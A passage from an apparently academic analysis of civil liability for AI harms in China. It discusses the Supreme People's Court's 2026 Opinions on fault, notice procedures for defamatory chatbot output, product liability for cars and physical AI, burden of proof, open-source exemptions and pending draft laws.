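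The user also had no evidence of actual loss, and the court found that the wrong answer had not materially affected the user's decision about where to apply. The claim would therefore probably have failed under strict liability too, which makes the case a poor test of how much the choice of rule matters.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, comments in the same report that a provider only has to take reasonable measures to make its model's output accurate, but is at fault as soon as the model generates prohibited content. The second rule is hard to tell apart from strict liability, because no amount of care would excuse the provider.

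Other cases have gone against providers. In *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*, Jiang Peishan (2026) mentions one in which a court held the provider liable after an AI system invented a criminal charge. The result may have been different because a false accusation damages a person's reputation, not just their finances. Liang reports that courts in copyright cases held platforms liable for letting users upload pictures of the superhero Ultraman and train models that produced lookalikes. The platforms profited from the service and lacked reasonable controls, though they had not made the pictures themselves.

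### The Supreme People's Court's guidance

The Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), or SPC Opinions, has 24 articles and took effect on 7 September 2026. Zhao classifies it as a judicial policy document, not legislation or a formal judicial interpretation. It creates no new law, so a judge must still base a provider's liability on the Civil Code or another statute. But it carries considerable practical authority because it is meant to make courts across the country rule consistently.

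It is unclear whether Shi has commented on the SPC Opinions.

#### How judges should assess fault

Article 3 makes ordinary fault the default. According to Zhao, the court's reason is that heavy liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young. The Hangzhou court gave a similar reason.

Judges assessing fault should consider the setting in which someone used the system, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how extensive the harm could be. They should also consider what developers and providers did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. A user's fault depends on how far they could foresee and control the damage.

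The list does not indicate which way each factor counts. If the irrigation software in the flooded house case is highly autonomous, one judge might excuse the developer for failing to foresee the error, while another might expect more testing from a company that sells such software. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, welcomes the SPC Opinions but says the test for fault still needs to be more workable. More judgments would help, and Article 22 calls for greater use of the courts' case database to guide judges.

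#### When a chatbot defames someone

Article 7 adapts the Code's notice procedure to text that a model writes by itself, filling the gap that arises when no user has posted anything. If the text harms a person's reputation, privacy or other personality rights, that person can notify the provider. If the provider does not promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the model from generating the content, it is liable for the resulting damage.

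Users who maliciously prompt a model into producing infringing content are liable. The provider can also be liable if it receives a notice and fails to take measures such as blocking the prompts.

In *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*, Lv (2026) reports the reasoning of Si Yanli, a deputy director of the research office of China's top court. Si says providers can hardly foresee what users will type and cannot review every answer, but can act once a victim notifies them. This reasoning is fair but incomplete, because the provider trained the model that generated the accusation, while a platform hosts posts it did not write.

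The procedure may also work less well for a model's output than for posts. A platform can delete a post, but a model may repeat the same accusation in other words to someone else, and the victim may never see it. The victim may recover little for harm that occurred before the notice, because the provider's breach is its failure to act on the notice, although Article 7 refers to the damage caused without separating the periods before and after.

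Victims have two ways around this. According to Jiang, the court's adjudication committee said judges may still use Article 1197 of the Code, which makes a provider liable without notice if it knew or should have known of the infringement. In urgent cases, victims can seek one of the Code's injunctions for personality rights, and Article 8 explains how these are used. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (Liu Yan, 2026) gives Si's example of someone whose face appears in a fake sexual video. If delay would cause harm that is hard to repair, a court can order the user to stop and the AI provider to take measures.

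#### Products and cars

The SPC Opinions keep product liability for AI with a physical form. Sun Haoliang (2026) writes in *规则转译* that a judge deciding whether such a product is defective should consider its nature and purpose, its capacity to learn and how much control the user has. Sun contrasts these products with generative AI, which mainly outputs information and does not directly injure anyone.

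This distinction leaves out the software company in the second version of the flooded house case. Its program has no physical form, but it opens valves and can flood a house. The neighbour could argue that what matters is the kind of harm the software can do.

The position is clearer for cars. Liu Xi (2026), in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*, reports that victims can claim product liability from the producer or seller if a defect causes an accident. If a defect in a car with driver assistance combines with the driver's carelessness, the victim can claim from both the driver and the producer or seller. This matters because some systems switch themselves off about a second before a crash, so the manufacturer can say the driver was in control.

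Shen Weixing, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for Studies on AI and Law, explains how liability is divided in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). Under Article 1172 of the Code, each side pays only its own share, as the developer and the farmer would in the flooded house case. So even a manufacturer strictly liable for the defect pays only part of the loss, unlike under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive.

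Fang describes this as a division according to the fault of the driver and of the product. That cannot be quite right, because a product cannot be at fault and the manufacturer is liable even without fault. The court would have to compare how much the defect and the driver's carelessness each contributed to the crash.

A mandatory national safety standard for driver assistance, which applies from 1 January 2027, will also affect these cases. Under Article 46 of the Product Quality Law, a car that fails the standard would be defective, but a manufacturer whose car meets it will probably argue that the car cannot be defective.

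The other is a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to the NPC Standing Committee for a first reading on 25 August 2026. The manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic offences that occur while a car's self-driving function is on. Cars with only driver assistance would still be treated as ordinary cars. This part of the draft deals with traffic offences, so it would not by itself determine who compensates an injured person.

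#### Who has to produce the evidence

After a road accident, a court can order the producer, seller or operator that controls the car's data to provide true and complete event records, as far as the case requires. This gives victims access to the evidence, but they still have to prove the defect. Ji Xuehong, a car industry researcher quoted by Liu Xi, had earlier suggested giving manufacturers more of the burden of proof, because they hold the information.

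In copyright cases, the developer has to do more. Liu Yan reports that the copyright owner must first offer evidence that the AI system generated the content and that this content is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about the sources of its training data, the training process and how the model operates. Li Jian, the head of the court's intellectual property division, justified this by pointing out that AI is opaque and outsiders cannot get the evidence.

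That argument applies equally to the neighbour with the flooded house, but the SPC Opinions give the neighbour less help. Under Article 17, courts must guide the parties on what to prove, and should use expert witnesses and technical investigators when a case raises technical questions about AI. China's general rules of evidence also let a court draw conclusions against a party that withholds evidence without good reason. These rules could help the neighbour considerably, but a firm duty like the one in copyright cases would be more reliable.

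#### Open-source software

According to the People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), courts may find someone who supplies free, open-source code not liable if they have publicly explained its functions and security risks. In other open-source cases, judges consider factors such as the licence and safety measures when deciding how far to reduce liability. Shen justifies this on the grounds that people who release free code cannot control what others build with it.

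The article *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* argues that a separate open-source defence is unnecessary. This has some force, because a careful volunteer is not at fault anyway. An exemption matters more under strict liability, where taking care is no excuse. But the open-source exemption in the SPC Opinions appears in the part on intellectual property, and it is unclear whether it also covers physical injuries. Fang also finds its limits unclear.

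### Where the scholars disagree

The SPC Opinions come closest to Hong Wu's position that fault should remain the general rule. Wu rejects both expanding product liability and making AI systems legal persons, because neither gives a coherent account of AI torts. On this view, a fault rule lets courts examine what each party did and deal with very different kinds of claim. That flexibility also makes outcomes hard to predict, as the list in Article 3 shows.

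Lin would grade liability by risk, but Xu Rongling thinks this confuses regulation with tort law. The SPC Opinions largely avoid the dispute by treating risk as one factor in assessing fault, so a court can expect more care when the danger is greater. Xu Rongling's objection is much weaker against this approach because the risk level no longer determines which liability rule applies. But the approach doesn't help someone injured by a dangerous system despite every reasonable precaution.

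Scholars who want to update product liability start from such victims. Ning and Li want AI designers to be strictly liable. They would also add ethical norms to the definition of a defect, to stop AI from "deliberately" harming people. Their proposal works better for robots than for chatbots, where it conflicts with the Hangzhou judgment.

*人工智能产品责任的立法更新* proposes a more detailed plan, under which a court deciding whether an AI product is unreasonably dangerous would consider its description, its interaction with other products, its capacity to learn and its updates. On causation, the article distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that replaces one. If a doctor makes a decision after reading a program's suggestion, the court has to ask whether that decision broke the causal link between the program and the harm. If the system acts alone, there may be no such decision to consider.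 The article also proposes a presumption of causation, which would help victims who cannot see how the system works more than a new definition of "product" would.

Zhu's proposal to presume fault against companies that handle personal information could bring Articles 3 and 7 of the SPC Opinions into conflict. Article 3 leaves room for the presumption because it preserves presumptions that other laws create. Article 7 makes a provider liable for a chatbot's false accusations if the provider fails to act after receiving a notice. A victim who never sent a notice could argue that the provider was handling personal information and must therefore prove that it was not at fault. The provider would answer that Article 7 is the more specific rule. The two articles do not resolve this, but the victim has the better argument if a statute creates the presumption, because a policy document cannot override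 a statute.

### Draft laws

Legislation could settle several of these disputes, but little is imminent. Scholars have drafted their own AI bills, including the *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), written by a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and translated by DigiChina. It is an unofficial proposal that courts cannot apply.

The revision of the Product Quality Law is official but is not in the legislative plan for 2026. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* recommends starting work on an AI law and this revision at the same time, so that safety rules and liability rules fit together. The case for doing so is strong, because under Article 46 whether a product is defective can depend on a safety standard. If officials write AI standards without considering compensation, they may unintentionally take away claims.
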